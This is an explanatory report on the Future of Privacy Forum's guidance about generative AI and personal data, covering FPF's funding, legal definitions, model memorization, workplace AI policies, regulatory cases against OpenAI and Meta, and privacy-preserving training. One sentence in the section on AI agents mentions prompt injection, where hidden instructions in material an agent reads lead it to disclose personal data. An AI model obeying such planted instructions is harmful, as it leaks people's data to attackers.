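# Future of Privacy Forum guidance on generative AI and data protection

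## What is the Future of Privacy Forum, and how does generative AI use personal data?

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a non-profit organization in Washington, D.C., that works on privacy and data policy. Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer, founded it in 2008. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, was previously chief privacy officer at the advertising company DoubleClick and then at AOL. FPF's staff write reports and compliance guides, track bills, comment on draft rules, and bring company privacy officers together with regulators and academics. FPF cannot make or enforce law, so its publications on data protection are interpretation and are not legally binding.

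Starting in 2023, FPF wrote a good deal about generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. Text generators run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text is about people, and users also type in personal details, so data protection law can apply at several points.

In 2024 FPF gathered this work into a Center for Artificial Intelligence. At the launch, it promised best practices, research and legislative tracking for its members, and a source of evidence for policymakers. A Leadership Council advises the Center. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists the council's thirty founding members. Eighteen worked for large businesses, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others included academics, a Connecticut state senator and a member of Italy's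 data protection authority.

### Who pays for it

FPF is funded by companies, foundations and government. The annual report lists more than 220 member organizations, and by April 2026 FPF put the figure at over 230 companies. As of August 2026, FPF charged start-ups and non-profits $15,000 for membership, and a seat on its Advisory Board came with membership at $35,000. Members that pay $100,000 or more are called "Guardians" and can consult FPF staff on their internal programs and product reviews. The Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative support FPF's work on young people's privacy. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy fund a research network on ways of analysing data while exposing less of it.

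ProPublica's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation*, a digest of the tax filings that FPF makes under its legal name, gives revenue of $9.12 million for 2023, 91.7% of it from contributions. The digest does not divide contributions by type of donor, so it is hard to say how much came from corporations. Spending exceeded revenue by $1.6 million in 2022 and about $4 million in 2023, and net assets fell from $7.0 million at the end of 2021 to $1.4 million at the end of 2023. With reserves this thin, FPF would presumably feel the loss of a few large members.

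The Future of Privacy Forum's *2021 Annual Report* (2022) had "Supporters" and "Financials" sections, but the report for 2024 has neither. The *Advisory Board* page gives some idea of the current corporate backers, since a seat comes with the $35,000 membership. In August 2026 it listed staff of OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere, TikTok, Snap and the data broker Acxiom. It also listed law professors and people from advocacy groups such as Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy & Technology, so being listed does not prove that someone paid.

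On 11 September 2024, FPF wrote to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, about a bill on AI and personal information. In a footnote to the letter, Future of Privacy Forum (2024) explained that its opinions "do not necessarily reflect the views of FPF's supporters or Advisory Board". Readers therefore shouldn't attribute FPF's opinions to supporters such as Microsoft, but the disclaimer doesn't rule out that supporters influenced FPF. The evidence that they didn't is mainly FPF's own claim, made when announcing new directors, that its board's input ensures that the work is "expert-driven and independent".

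Corporate funding matters more for compliance guidance than for general commentary, because companies act on the guidance. Much of the law on generative AI is unsettled, and when a rule can be read two ways, one reading is usually cheaper for FPF's members. For example, if personal information exists inside AI models, businesses may have to apply deletion rights to the models themselves. In its California letter, FPF warned that this "could disincentivize AI model development in California". Several of the developers that would bear the cost have staff on FPF's advisory bodies. The warning may still be right, but these ties are a reason to check what an FPF text cites and whether it reports the other side. The California letter does report the other side, though mostly in its footnotes, where FPF cites a lawyer and a technical paper that go against the view set out at length in the body.

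In a letter to Polonetsky in April 2025, Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), also questioned FPF's claim to be a neutral mediator. He accused FPF of using federal grants to promote the Biden administration's AI agenda, and of later retitling a press release to hide this. The change of title is easy to check because the letter cites an archived copy of the original release. The motive is Cruz's inference, and he is a political opponent of the policy.

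### What counts as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Because the definition includes people who are identifiable but not yet identified, a postal address with no name attached counts as personal data if somebody could reasonably find out who lives there.

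The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which gives Californians rights such as access and deletion, uses the term "personal information". This covers information that identifies, relates to or describes a particular consumer or household, or that someone could reasonably link to one, directly or indirectly.

In the letter to Newsom, FPF called these definitions "substantively similar". That seems fair for the core wording, since both depend on whether information relates to someone who can be singled out. But California's definition also covers households, which the European one does not mention. More importantly for AI, *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, points out that developers often draw training text from publicly available information, which U.S. privacy laws exempt. The GDPR has no such general exemption. The same web page can therefore fall under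 European law and outside Californian law, despite the similar definitions.

The definitions also diverged slightly on 28 September 2024, when Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1008, the bill FPF had written about. Under California's amended definition, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as AI systems that can output it. The GDPR's definition has no equivalent wording.

### One address in a language model

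Suppose Ana Ruiz runs a gardening club whose newsletter, which anyone can read online, gives her name and her home address, 14 Larch Road. A developer's software copies the newsletter along with billions of other pages. The address is now ordinary text in a file, where a text search could find it, and it is plainly personal data under the GDPR. The developer may then clean the collection, for instance by removing duplicate pages or strings that look like phone numbers, which may or may not remove the address.

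Next, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in a fixed table. "Ana" might be one token and "Ruiz" two. The line from the newsletter becomes a short row of numbers, and anyone with the table can turn the row back into the exact line, so tokenizing alone doesn't hide any personal data in it.

Inside the model, each token's number selects a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts these lists to reflect how tokens occur together in text. Francis and colleagues give the example of "Tom" and "Cruise", whose tokens end up more closely related than those of "Tom" and "elevator".

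In training, the model makes a very long series of guesses. For each one, it takes the tokens so far, say "Ana Ruiz, 14", and assigns every token in its table a probability of coming next. If the model gives the right answer, "Larch", a probability of *p*, the training program scores the guess as −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is small. The program then shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the score. The weights, which include the embeddings, are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine the model's predictions.

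Deleting the newsletter after training would not change the model's weights. The weights contain no entry labelled "Ruiz" that an engineer could look up. Training on the newsletter slightly adjusted a great many numbers, which were also adjusted by training on millions of other pages. Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether such weights contain personal data.

A user now asks the finished product where Ana Ruiz of the gardening club lives. The question, or prompt, is itself personal data because it is about an identifiable person, regardless of what the model has learned. Another user might paste in a letter to Ruiz that includes her address and ask for a politer version. The service then handles her address even if the newsletter was never in the training data. If the provider keeps prompts for further training, the address may end up in the training data that way.

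To answer, the model produces a token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts the next. The probability of a particular string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the address has six tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole address appears about 53% of the time. At 0.1 each, it appears about once in a million attempts. These figures are illustrative and assume that the system picks tokens at the model's own probabilities. The model may also answer with a fluent but wrong address. A false statement about Ruiz still relates to her, so it is also personal data under the GDPR's definition, and its inaccuracy is an additional problem.

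A model memorizes training text when it learns the text so closely that it can reproduce it exactly or almost exactly. For example, a model has memorized Ana Ruiz's address if it completes "Ana Ruiz, 14" with "Larch Road" because that line was in its training text, not because a user or search tool just supplied it.

### The model and the system

Like most users, Ruiz only uses a model as part of a system. The model is the trained network, and the system is that network plus the software around it, such as the chat window, filters, search tools and interfaces that let other programs send requests.

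Even if a model wasn't trained on a newsletter containing someone's address, it can be part of a system that finds the newsletter through a live web search and gives out the address. Or the model may have memorized the address while a filter in the system blocks any answer that contains it. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, so somebody who obtained a copy of them could run the model without the filter. If a chatbot gives out someone's address, it therefore takes further testing to learn whether the model memorized it.

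The law does not always distinguish AI systems from models. Francis and colleagues observe that Assembly Bill 1008 refers to AI "systems" without defining the word, while an earlier draft named "the model weights of artificial neural networks". A company that wants to honour a deletion request needs to know whether the legislature meant the system or the model, because the cheapest measures change the system without changing the model.

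### The documents

FPF or its staff write institutional texts on behalf of the organization. Event summaries report what invited experts said, and those experts' views may not be FPF's. None of the six documents below is a guest post, which would represent only its author's opinion.

- 2023: a checklist for organizations whose staff use generative AI. Institutional text.
- 2024: *Generative AI for Organizational Use: Internal Policy Considerations*, the updated version of that guidance, which FPF announced in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Newly Updated Guidance*. Institutional text.
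- 2024: *Navigating Governance Frameworks for Generative AI Systems in the Asia-Pacific*. Institutional text.
- 11 September 2024: the letter to Governor Newsom on Assembly Bill 1008. Institutional text.
- 2024, after the signing on 28 September: *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, a blog post by FPF staff. Institutional text.
- 27 November 2024 (the date of the meeting): Smith's *Technologist Roundtable*, written with a colleague. Event summary.

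## What does FPF tell organizations to put in their generative AI policies?

In July 2023 FPF published *Generative AI for Organizational Use* by Ezzell (2023), a short checklist for employers whose staff had begun to use tools like ChatGPT. Amber Ezzell, a policy counsel at FPF, drew on conversations with more than 30 experts in technology, law and policy. In its announcement, *FPF Releases Generative AI Internal Policy Checklist To Guide Development of Policies*, FPF referred instead to experts from over 30 companies and organizations. FPF named none of the experts in either document, so readers can't tell how many worked for companies that sell generative AI or that fund FPF.

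The conversations showed that some employers banned the tools unless staff got approval first, some allowed them with restrictions, and some had no policy. This variation probably explains why the checklist leaves so much for each employer to decide. FPF offered it as a "starting point" for employers without a policy and a "final check" for those that had one.

Ezzell also says employers with no time to write a full policy should at least form a team from departments such as legal, privacy and human resources (HR). The team should tell staff which uses are acceptable, name someone to ask about everything else, and say when more detailed rules will follow. The rules should cover contractors and interns too.

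### The four areas of the checklist

Existing laws apply to generative AI, so Ezzell wants employers to review their privacy, security and data use policies. The people who buy software should set criteria for approving products with generative features, including updates to existing products. Employers should also check their vendor contracts, because some U.S. state laws restrict the "sale" or "sharing" of personal data, and a vendor's use of what staff type in may count as either. If it does, the employer has to notify consumers and honour their "Do Not Sell" requests. Vendors must also support requests for access and deletion. For instance, if a customer service worker pastes a complaint into a chatbot and the customer later asks for deletion, the employer may need the vendor's help to erase the copy.

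**Training.** Staff should learn how the tools handle personal data and what mistakes they make. Employers should regularly remind staff of data protection principles such as data minimization (using no more personal data than a task needs). Employers should also assign someone to follow changes in law and technology, and make sure all staff know how to reach that person.

**Disclosure of use.** FPF says staff should use only employer-approved tools, and employers should decide whether staff sign up with a work email address. Employers should also give staff a way to record their use of the tools and tell them when to disclose that work is AI-made.

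Employees remain responsible for what they produce with a chatbot, whose outputs may be wrong, out of date or biased. Ezzell considers checking most important for documents whose accuracy someone must legally certify, such as court filings and financial reports. Even so, she says only that employees "are encouraged to" verify outputs. She is firmer that someone should check computer code for security flaws.

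### What changed in June 2024

In its 2024 update, *Generative AI for Organizational Use*, the Future of Privacy Forum changed the subtitle from "Internal Policy Checklist" to "Internal Policy Considerations". FPF cited the same 30-odd experts and mentioned no new consultations. It kept most of the text but changed several rules.

| Subject | July 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entering confidential information in a prompt | Avoid, unless the data is "processed locally and/or subject to appropriate controls" | Avoid where the tool's terms don't make clear whether the data is protected; the same goes for any personal data |
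| Asking a tool to output confidential information | Avoid, with the same exception | Avoid, with no exception |
| Records of use | Staff may need a way to document use, for example by saving prompts and chat transcripts | The same, without the example |
| AI-made work | The employer tells staff when they must disclose it | The employer should require staff to disclose it |
| Limits by job | Typically no blanket bans by job title | No such advice; publish approved and prohibited uses, and let staff propose new ones |
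| Payment to rights holders | The employer decides whether and when to pay people whose intellectual property an output draws on | No mention of payment |

The new rule on prompts is easier to follow because an ordinary employee can look up a vendor's terms of service, or ask the legal department to, but can hardly judge whether the vendor's controls are "appropriate". However, terms are only promises, and even if a vendor promises not to train on prompts, the employer's own settings may let every manager read the chat history. The rule also fits badly where an employer runs a model on its own computers, since there may be no terms that promise protection even though the data never leaves the building.

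The rule applies where it is "not clear" whether the tool protects the data, so taken literally, it doesn't cover a tool whose terms explicitly let the vendor reuse whatever people type. FPF surely meant to cover such tools, and an employer that borrows the sentence should reword it to include them.

The change on payment looks like an editing accident. FPF kept the 2023 sentence but removed the words about compensation, so employers "should decide whether, to what extent, and in what situations", without being told what to decide. The original advice was hard to follow anyway, because someone using a chatbot can rarely tell whose work an answer draws on. FPF doesn't explain why it dropped chat transcripts either. Transcripts let an employer see what staff did, but they are also more personal data to secure and eventually delete.

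The update also adds material on enforcement, high-risk uses and duties that continue after a tool is in place. Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, impose extra duties on uses they class as high-risk and prohibit certain others, so FPF wants employers to work out where their uses fall before they settle their policies. FPF stresses that organizations need to repeat impact assessments, which are written analyses of how a system might harm people and what the organization will do about it. It cited the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which required organizations using high-risk systems to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification.

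### An example: summarizing staff reviews

Suppose an HR employee at a company in Denver wants a chatbot to summarize the year's staff reviews before a meeting about promotions.

Under the 2023 checklist, working in HR does not rule out using generative AI. Ezzell uses HR as an example of why employers should avoid blanket bans. An employer can let HR staff use ChatGPT but forbid them to enter employees' names, addresses or social security numbers. But Ezzell counts data about employees as potentially confidential, and she asks for special care with workplace data that could lead to discrimination claims. The HR employee should therefore keep the reviews out of an ordinary public chatbot. She may use a model that runs on the company's own computers, or an outside service with suitable controls on access and use. Either is enough because of the "and/or" in the rule. She then checks the summaries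 against the reviews, and saves the transcript if her employer wants it.

Deleting the names would offer limited protection, because a review of "the night-shift supervisor at the Denver warehouse" still identifies the supervisor to anyone at the company.

Under the 2024 version, she needs approval for this particular use of the tool and then has to check its terms. She may enter the reviews only if the terms make clear that the vendor protects prompts, because the reviews are personal data even without names. But staff "should not prompt generative AI tools to output sensitive or confidential information", and FPF's examples of such information still include data about employees, which a summary of the reviews would contain. Read literally, the 2024 version forbids the task however secure the tool is. FPF can hardly have intended this, since there would be little point in letting her enter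 reviews that she couldn't ask the tool to summarize. But an employer that copied the quoted sentence into its policy would ban a good deal of ordinary HR work.

If the company lets her go ahead, she must disclose that the summaries are AI-made. The company should also check whether using them for promotions counts as high-risk under any law that applies to it, and whether it must do an impact assessment. FPF adds that concerns such as avoiding bias may override an accurate output. It gives no example, but one might be a summary that correctly mentions someone's long medical leave, which should not affect a decision about promotion.

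### Algorithmic disgorgement and the two cases

Algorithmic disgorgement is an order to delete unlawfully obtained or used data, along with the models and algorithms that a company built with it. The rationale is that the company would otherwise keep much of the benefit of breaking the law, because deleting training data doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it.

FPF's example is Avast, which makes antivirus software. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main U.S. consumer protection agency, accused Avast of collecting people's browsing histories through its software and selling them without proper notice or consent, while telling customers that it would protect them from tracking. According to the FTC, Avast sold the data to more than 100 third parties through a subsidiary called Jumpshot. The FTC required Avast to pay $16.5 million and to delete the browsing data it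 had transferred to Jumpshot, along with any products or algorithms Jumpshot derived from that data. Digital Policy Alert's *Finalised order in FTC investigation into Avast* records that the order became final on 26 June 2024.

The other case concerns hiring. iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, paid $365,000 to settle a suit by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. FPF describes it as the agency's first action against an employer for using AI to discriminate against job applicants. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, a rule that ordinary code can apply without AI.

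Neither case involved generative AI, but both support FPF's broader point that regulators apply existing law to automated systems, and nothing in the reasoning behind disgorgement would exempt a language model. FPF addresses its warning to organizations that "develop or use" generative AI, but these two groups face very different risks. An employer that only subscribes to a chatbot would lose a tool if a regulator ordered the developer to delete the model. An employer risks an order of its own if it trains or adapts a model on customer or staff data it had no right to use.

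### What has happened to the laws FPF cited

The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the annual impact assessments, the duty FPF had cited. It still requires disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

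The replacement covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people, including employment decisions. According to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*, organizations using such tools must notify the people concerned beforehand, explain adverse decisions, and offer human review on request. The Denver company would probably have to do all of this for its staff if the chatbot's summaries strongly influenced promotions.

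The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*). Early enforcement may also be light, because Colorado's attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that such a statement is not binding.

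Federal policy has also changed since 2024, when FPF quoted the EEOC's promise to tackle workplace bias "regardless of the form it takes" and cited a joint statement in which four federal agencies said that existing law covers automated systems. FPF staff members Gray and Rice (2026) report in *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* that an executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, in which a rule that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others. In June 2026 the Justice Department also called the EEOC's guidelines on employment discrimination constitutionally suspect. The statute has not changed, and workers and many state agencies can still sue under it or under state law. The executive order doesn't concern direct discrimination, such as an explicit age limit like the one alleged against iTutorGroup.

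In October 2025 FPF posted another copy of *Generative AI for Organizational Use* (2024). FPF calls the text a "living document", but the wording and the June 2024 cover date are unchanged, and the copy still includes the Colorado act and the joint statement. An employer relying on it today would base its yearly assessments on the Colorado act, which has been repealed. Yearly assessments may still be wise, and the GDPR requires impact assessments for risky uses of personal data.

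### What the guidance leaves out

In the 2024 version, FPF says it has not tried to cover "critical issues" such as continuous monitoring and testing, notice or consent, and oversight by the board of directors. It also leaves aside developers' legal grounds for training on personal data. For the Denver company, the missing advice on notice matters most. FPF suggests that the people who approve a tool consider being open with those affected, but it doesn't say whether the company should tell staff that a chatbot is processing their reviews.

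A more basic weakness is the lack of evidence that such policies work. The consultations show what a group of practitioners thought sensible in mid-2023, but not whether employers with these rules leak less personal data or whether staff follow them. FPF could have asked the same people a year later which rules had worked, but it reported no such follow-up.

Hong Kong's privacy regulator published a checklist for employers in 2025 that covers some of what FPF's checklist omits. Veloz and Ruehr list its main recommendations in *GenAI in the Workplace*. Employers should specify the types and amounts of data that staff may enter, say when to anonymize outputs, prepare a plan for AI incidents, state the consequences of breaking the rules, and give staff a way to provide feedback. Apart from the types of data, neither version of FPF's checklist includes any of this. An incident plan seems the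 most useful addition, since someone will eventually paste in the wrong file.

### AI agents at work

Both versions assume that a person types a request and reads the answer. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as searching files, filling in forms and sending emails, and decides for itself which steps to take. *Minding Mindful Machines*, a brief for FPF (Berrick, 2025), explains why agents are harder to control. An agent may choose which personal data to collect. An attacker can also get it to disclose that data by hiding instructions in material it reads, a technique called prompt injection.

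Errors also accumulate across steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task without error about 60% of the time and a twenty-step task about 36% of the time. Berrick suggests that employers may want to keep agents away from decisions that significantly affect people until accuracy improves. For instance, an employer might let an agent read a bank balance but not move money. He also wants staff trained well enough that they don't become "rubber stamps", and cites the 2024 guidance for this.

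Gray and Rice go much further in their August 2026 guidance on AI in hiring and employment. They judge risk by how sensitive the data and the system's inferences are, how much discretion the system has, how close its output is to the final decision, and how much that decision matters. Two of their examples closely fit the Denver case. A system that uses past reviews to suggest training courses to employees is lower-risk, while one that uses the same reviews to suggest to supervisors whom to dismiss is higher-risk. The 2024 rule on prompts would apply equally to both, because it covers only what goes into the tool.

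For agents, Gray and Rice describe five levels of authority, with examples of how an employer might assign them:

- No autonomous authority: dismissing someone.
- The AI advises and a person decides: ranking job candidates.
- The AI acts once a person has approved: processing payroll.
- The AI acts and a person reviews it afterwards: approving time off.
- The AI acts alone within set limits: generating reports.

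An agent with several functions may need several levels, and the employer has to make sure that actions at a less restricted level don't bypass approvals required at another.

This guidance also covers much of what FPF left out in 2024. It recommends that employers monitor systems continuously and tell people before AI begins to affect their evaluation. In the press release *FPF and Leading Companies Release Risk Assessment Framework and Updated Best Practices*, Gray called auditing and monitoring after deployment "no longer optional", but they remain voluntary where no law requires them. An employer whose marketing team uses a chatbot still has only the 2024 text for guidance.

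FPF released the new guidance jointly with Dayforce, LinkedIn, UKG, Workday and Beamery, all of which sell software for hiring or managing staff. The acknowledgements mention no union or other workers' group. Under the guidance, employers are mainly responsible for informing applicants and staff, while software developers are mainly responsible for informing employers. A fair argument for this is that the employer deals with these people directly and knows how it uses the tool, but the arrangement also costs less for the companies that helped write the guidance.

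## What does FPF say about personal data in training and outputs?

In 2023 few countries had laws on generative AI, but many had data protection laws that already applied to it. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, FPF's vice president for global privacy, argued that year that data protection authorities had become the technology's first regulators, in *How Data Protection Authorities Are De Facto Regulating Generative AI*. Developers need huge amounts of personal data, and the authorities could already investigate how companies use it and order them to stop. Her examples included Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in March and the South Korean authority's fine of 3.6 million won (about $3,000) against OpenAI in July for failing to report a data breach promptly.

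FPF's 2024 report on the Asia-Pacific compared Australia, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Only China had binding rules written specifically for generative AI. The other four relied on existing laws, including data protection acts, and on voluntary guidance.

Zanfir-Fortuna was right that data protection authorities acted first, but they have been much slower to establish what the law requires of developers, as the Italian case illustrates.

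### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT suffered a data breach. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to make changes. Within weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

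In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, the first under the GDPR for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). It found that OpenAI had started training on personal data without first identifying a legal ground. It also objected to OpenAI's privacy policy, the lack of age checks at launch and the company's failure to notify the regulator of the breach. OpenAI had not run a public information campaign that the Garante ordered in 2023, so the Garante ordered a six-month one.

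On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) relied only on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante had no power to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where it is established for processing that affects people across borders. Ireland's authority had formally recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, almost nine months before the Garante adopted its decision.

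The Garante replied that the violations it had punished had ended before that date, and that it had sent Ireland the files on those that were continuing. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The court added that the Garante's approach would force a judge to examine the merits of each violation just to determine which authority was competent. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

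The ruling therefore gives no guidance on whether a developer may train on personal data copied from the web. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, presumes the Irish authority will take up the allegations. The day after the ruling, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal.

The Garante has fined other providers of generative AI. In April 2025 it fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, according to Slaughter and May's *To enforce or not*. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI €158,000 for failings including completing an impact assessment late and appointing an EU representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The GDPR requires a representative only from companies with no establishment in the EU, so the Rome court's reasoning presumably wouldn't help Character.AI.

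As of March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. Cross-Border Data Forum points out that authorities have nonetheless changed what companies do. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts after pressure from the Irish authority, and it resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok after the same authority took it to court. But other developers can learn little from a negotiated settlement about what the law requires. Brazil's dealings with Meta offer more detail, because the authority published its reasons at each stage.

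### Brazil's order against Meta

Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* covers three decisions in a case involving Meta. Meta had changed its privacy policy so that from 26 June 2024 it could train generative AI on "publicly available" information from its users. On 2 July, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop immediately.

Meta relied on legitimate interests, a legal ground that lets an organization use personal data without consent unless people's rights outweigh its interest. The ANPD's first objection was that photos and posts can reveal someone's religion, politics or sex life. Brazilian law does not accept legitimate interests as a ground for using such sensitive data, and allows its use only with consent or where it is indispensable for certain purposes, such as preventing fraud.

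Even where no sensitive data was involved, the ANPD thought Meta's argument was weak because people could not reasonably have expected this use. They had posted to keep in touch with friends and family, often long before the policy changed. Meta told EU users about the change by email and in its apps, but Brazilians could learn of it only by reading the updated policy. Brazilians who wanted to opt out had to go through eight steps to reach the form. People without accounts, who may appear in other people's posts, were even less likely to hear of the change.

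The last objection concerned children's data, which Brazilian law allows companies to use only in the child's best interest. A company that relies on legitimate interests must document what it considers the child's best interest to be, how it weighed that against its own interests, and why the risks to children are not excessive. Meta did not explain in its policy how AI training would benefit children or how the company would protect them.

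Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the ANPD refused to lift the suspension, because Meta had promised safeguards without saying when it would introduce them. The agency did give Meta five more working days to certify that it had stopped.

On 30 August, after Meta submitted a plan, the ANPD let it resume training on everything except data about people under 18. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before training started, and to give users and non-users a link to an opt-out form that took "fewer clicks". It also promised to pseudonymize the data (replace names and other direct identifiers) before pre-training and to guard against attempts to re-identify people.

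These conditions address the complaints about notice and the opt-out reasonably well, but they don't resolve the first objection. If the law requires consent before Meta may train on a post about someone's illness, an easy opt-out is not enough, because a person who ignores an email has not consented. The ANPD left the question of legitimate interests to its full inspection.

FPF lists other gaps. The decisions don't make clear whether Meta had already trained on Brazilians' posts before the suspension, or what would happen to that data. They also don't explain how Meta would exclude data about minors. This could be difficult, since adults post a lot about their children and Meta can't identify those posts from the age of the account holder.

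The inspection was apparently still open in 2025, when ANPD (2025) set out rules for outside groups that want to contribute to its cases, prompted by requests from the consumer institute IDEC and the children's organization Instituto Alana to join the Meta case. The agency does not appear to have issued a final decision since. According to Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, by October 2026 it had completed only eight of the 36 sanction proceedings it had opened since 2020, and its planned AI rules were still pending. Sanction proceedings are a later stage than an inspection, so the Meta case may not be among the 36, but the backlog makes a quick outcome unlikely. However, the ANPD can act forcefully on children's data, as it did in August 2026 when it fined TikTok's Brazilian company R$153.7 million.

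FPF had expected the final determinations to offer "critical insight" into enforcement in Brazil and elsewhere. For now, a developer planning to train on Brazilians' data has to rely on the August 2024 conditions, which the ANPD accepted from one company while still investigating.

### Measures before and during training

Pseudonymization is one of several technical measures that a company can offer a regulator. At two FPF roundtables, on 27 November 2024 and 17 July 2025, academic experts explained such measures to data protection authorities. The opinions below are the experts', not FPF's. Smith names the four researchers who attended the second meeting, one of whom also worked at Microsoft, but her summary doesn't show who said what.

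At the first meeting, the experts discussed four ways to reduce what a model learns about people. The simplest is data cleaning, which works best for details with a fixed format, such as phone numbers. It is harder for addresses, which people write in many ways, and nothing on a web page marks which sentences are about Ana Ruiz. A developer could train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to look for those sentences. At the second meeting, the experts thought a classifier could feasibly find every passage from the first *Harry Potter* book, but that doing the same for every copyrighted book was less feasible. Finding every person would presumably be even harder.

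Deduplication removes repeated text, which models are more likely to memorize. But developers have to decide how similar two passages must be to count as duplicates. Models also memorize some text because it is unusual, so a model may memorize Ruiz's address even if it appears only once.

A developer can also train on synthetic data, which is artificial text that replaces real records. The experts warned that this doesn't guarantee privacy, because much depends on how the developer generates the text. For instance, a generator that has memorized real addresses could copy them into the new data. Synthetic data can also make a model overconfident or cause it to behave unexpectedly.

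Differential privacy is the only one of the four with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Take two training sets, *D* and *D′*, which are identical except that only one of them contains Ruiz's newsletter. A training procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible trained models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*],

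and if the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. When ε is 0.1, adding the newsletter can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely. When ε is 3, the factor is about 20, which is a much weaker promise. Developers usually achieve this by capping each record's influence on the weights and adding random noise, and in practice they accept a slightly looser version of the guarantee.

This form of the guarantee covers one record, but Ruiz's address may be in many. If fifty pages contain it, the limit for all of them together is e^(50ε), which is about 148 when ε is 0.1. A developer therefore needs to know which records belong to which person. According to Smith, the experts thought differential privacy might be more useful in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialized data set) than in pre-training on a vast unstructured one. Fine-tuning data also tend to be more sensitive.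 The main drawback is that the model becomes worse at rare but valuable knowledge. This is hard to avoid because a training program can have little basis for distinguishing a rare medical fact from a private address if each appears only once or twice.

Developers also collect personal data once a product is in use. One expert described services that keep a conversation for longer when the user gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, and that treat the click as consent to train on the conversation. Someone who marks down a wrong answer about Ruiz might therefore hand over a conversation about her without her consent. The group expected a shortage of good open data to push companies to use more of such material.

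### Removing information after training

Deleting a page doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. The surest remedy is exact unlearning, in which the developer removes the data from the training set and retrains the model from scratch. This guarantees that the new model was not trained on the deleted text, but few developers could afford to do it for every deletion request.

Sharding reduces the computation needed for retraining. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, trains a small model on each and combines the results. Each small model is trained in stages, and the developer saves a copy of it before every stage. Suppose there are 20 equal shards with ten equal stages each, and Ruiz's newsletter is in the eighth stage of one shard. The developer goes back to the copy saved before that stage and repeats the last three stages without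 the newsletter, which means retraining on 1.5% of the data. But it has to store 200 copies and keep track of where every document went. If other pages with Ruiz's address are spread over all 20 shards, most of the saving disappears.

Developers could also collect deletion requests and deal with them together the next time they train a model. Some of the experts doubted that companies would do this. Removing a lot of data at once may make the model worse, and as a family of models matures, developers may update an old model rather than train a new one.

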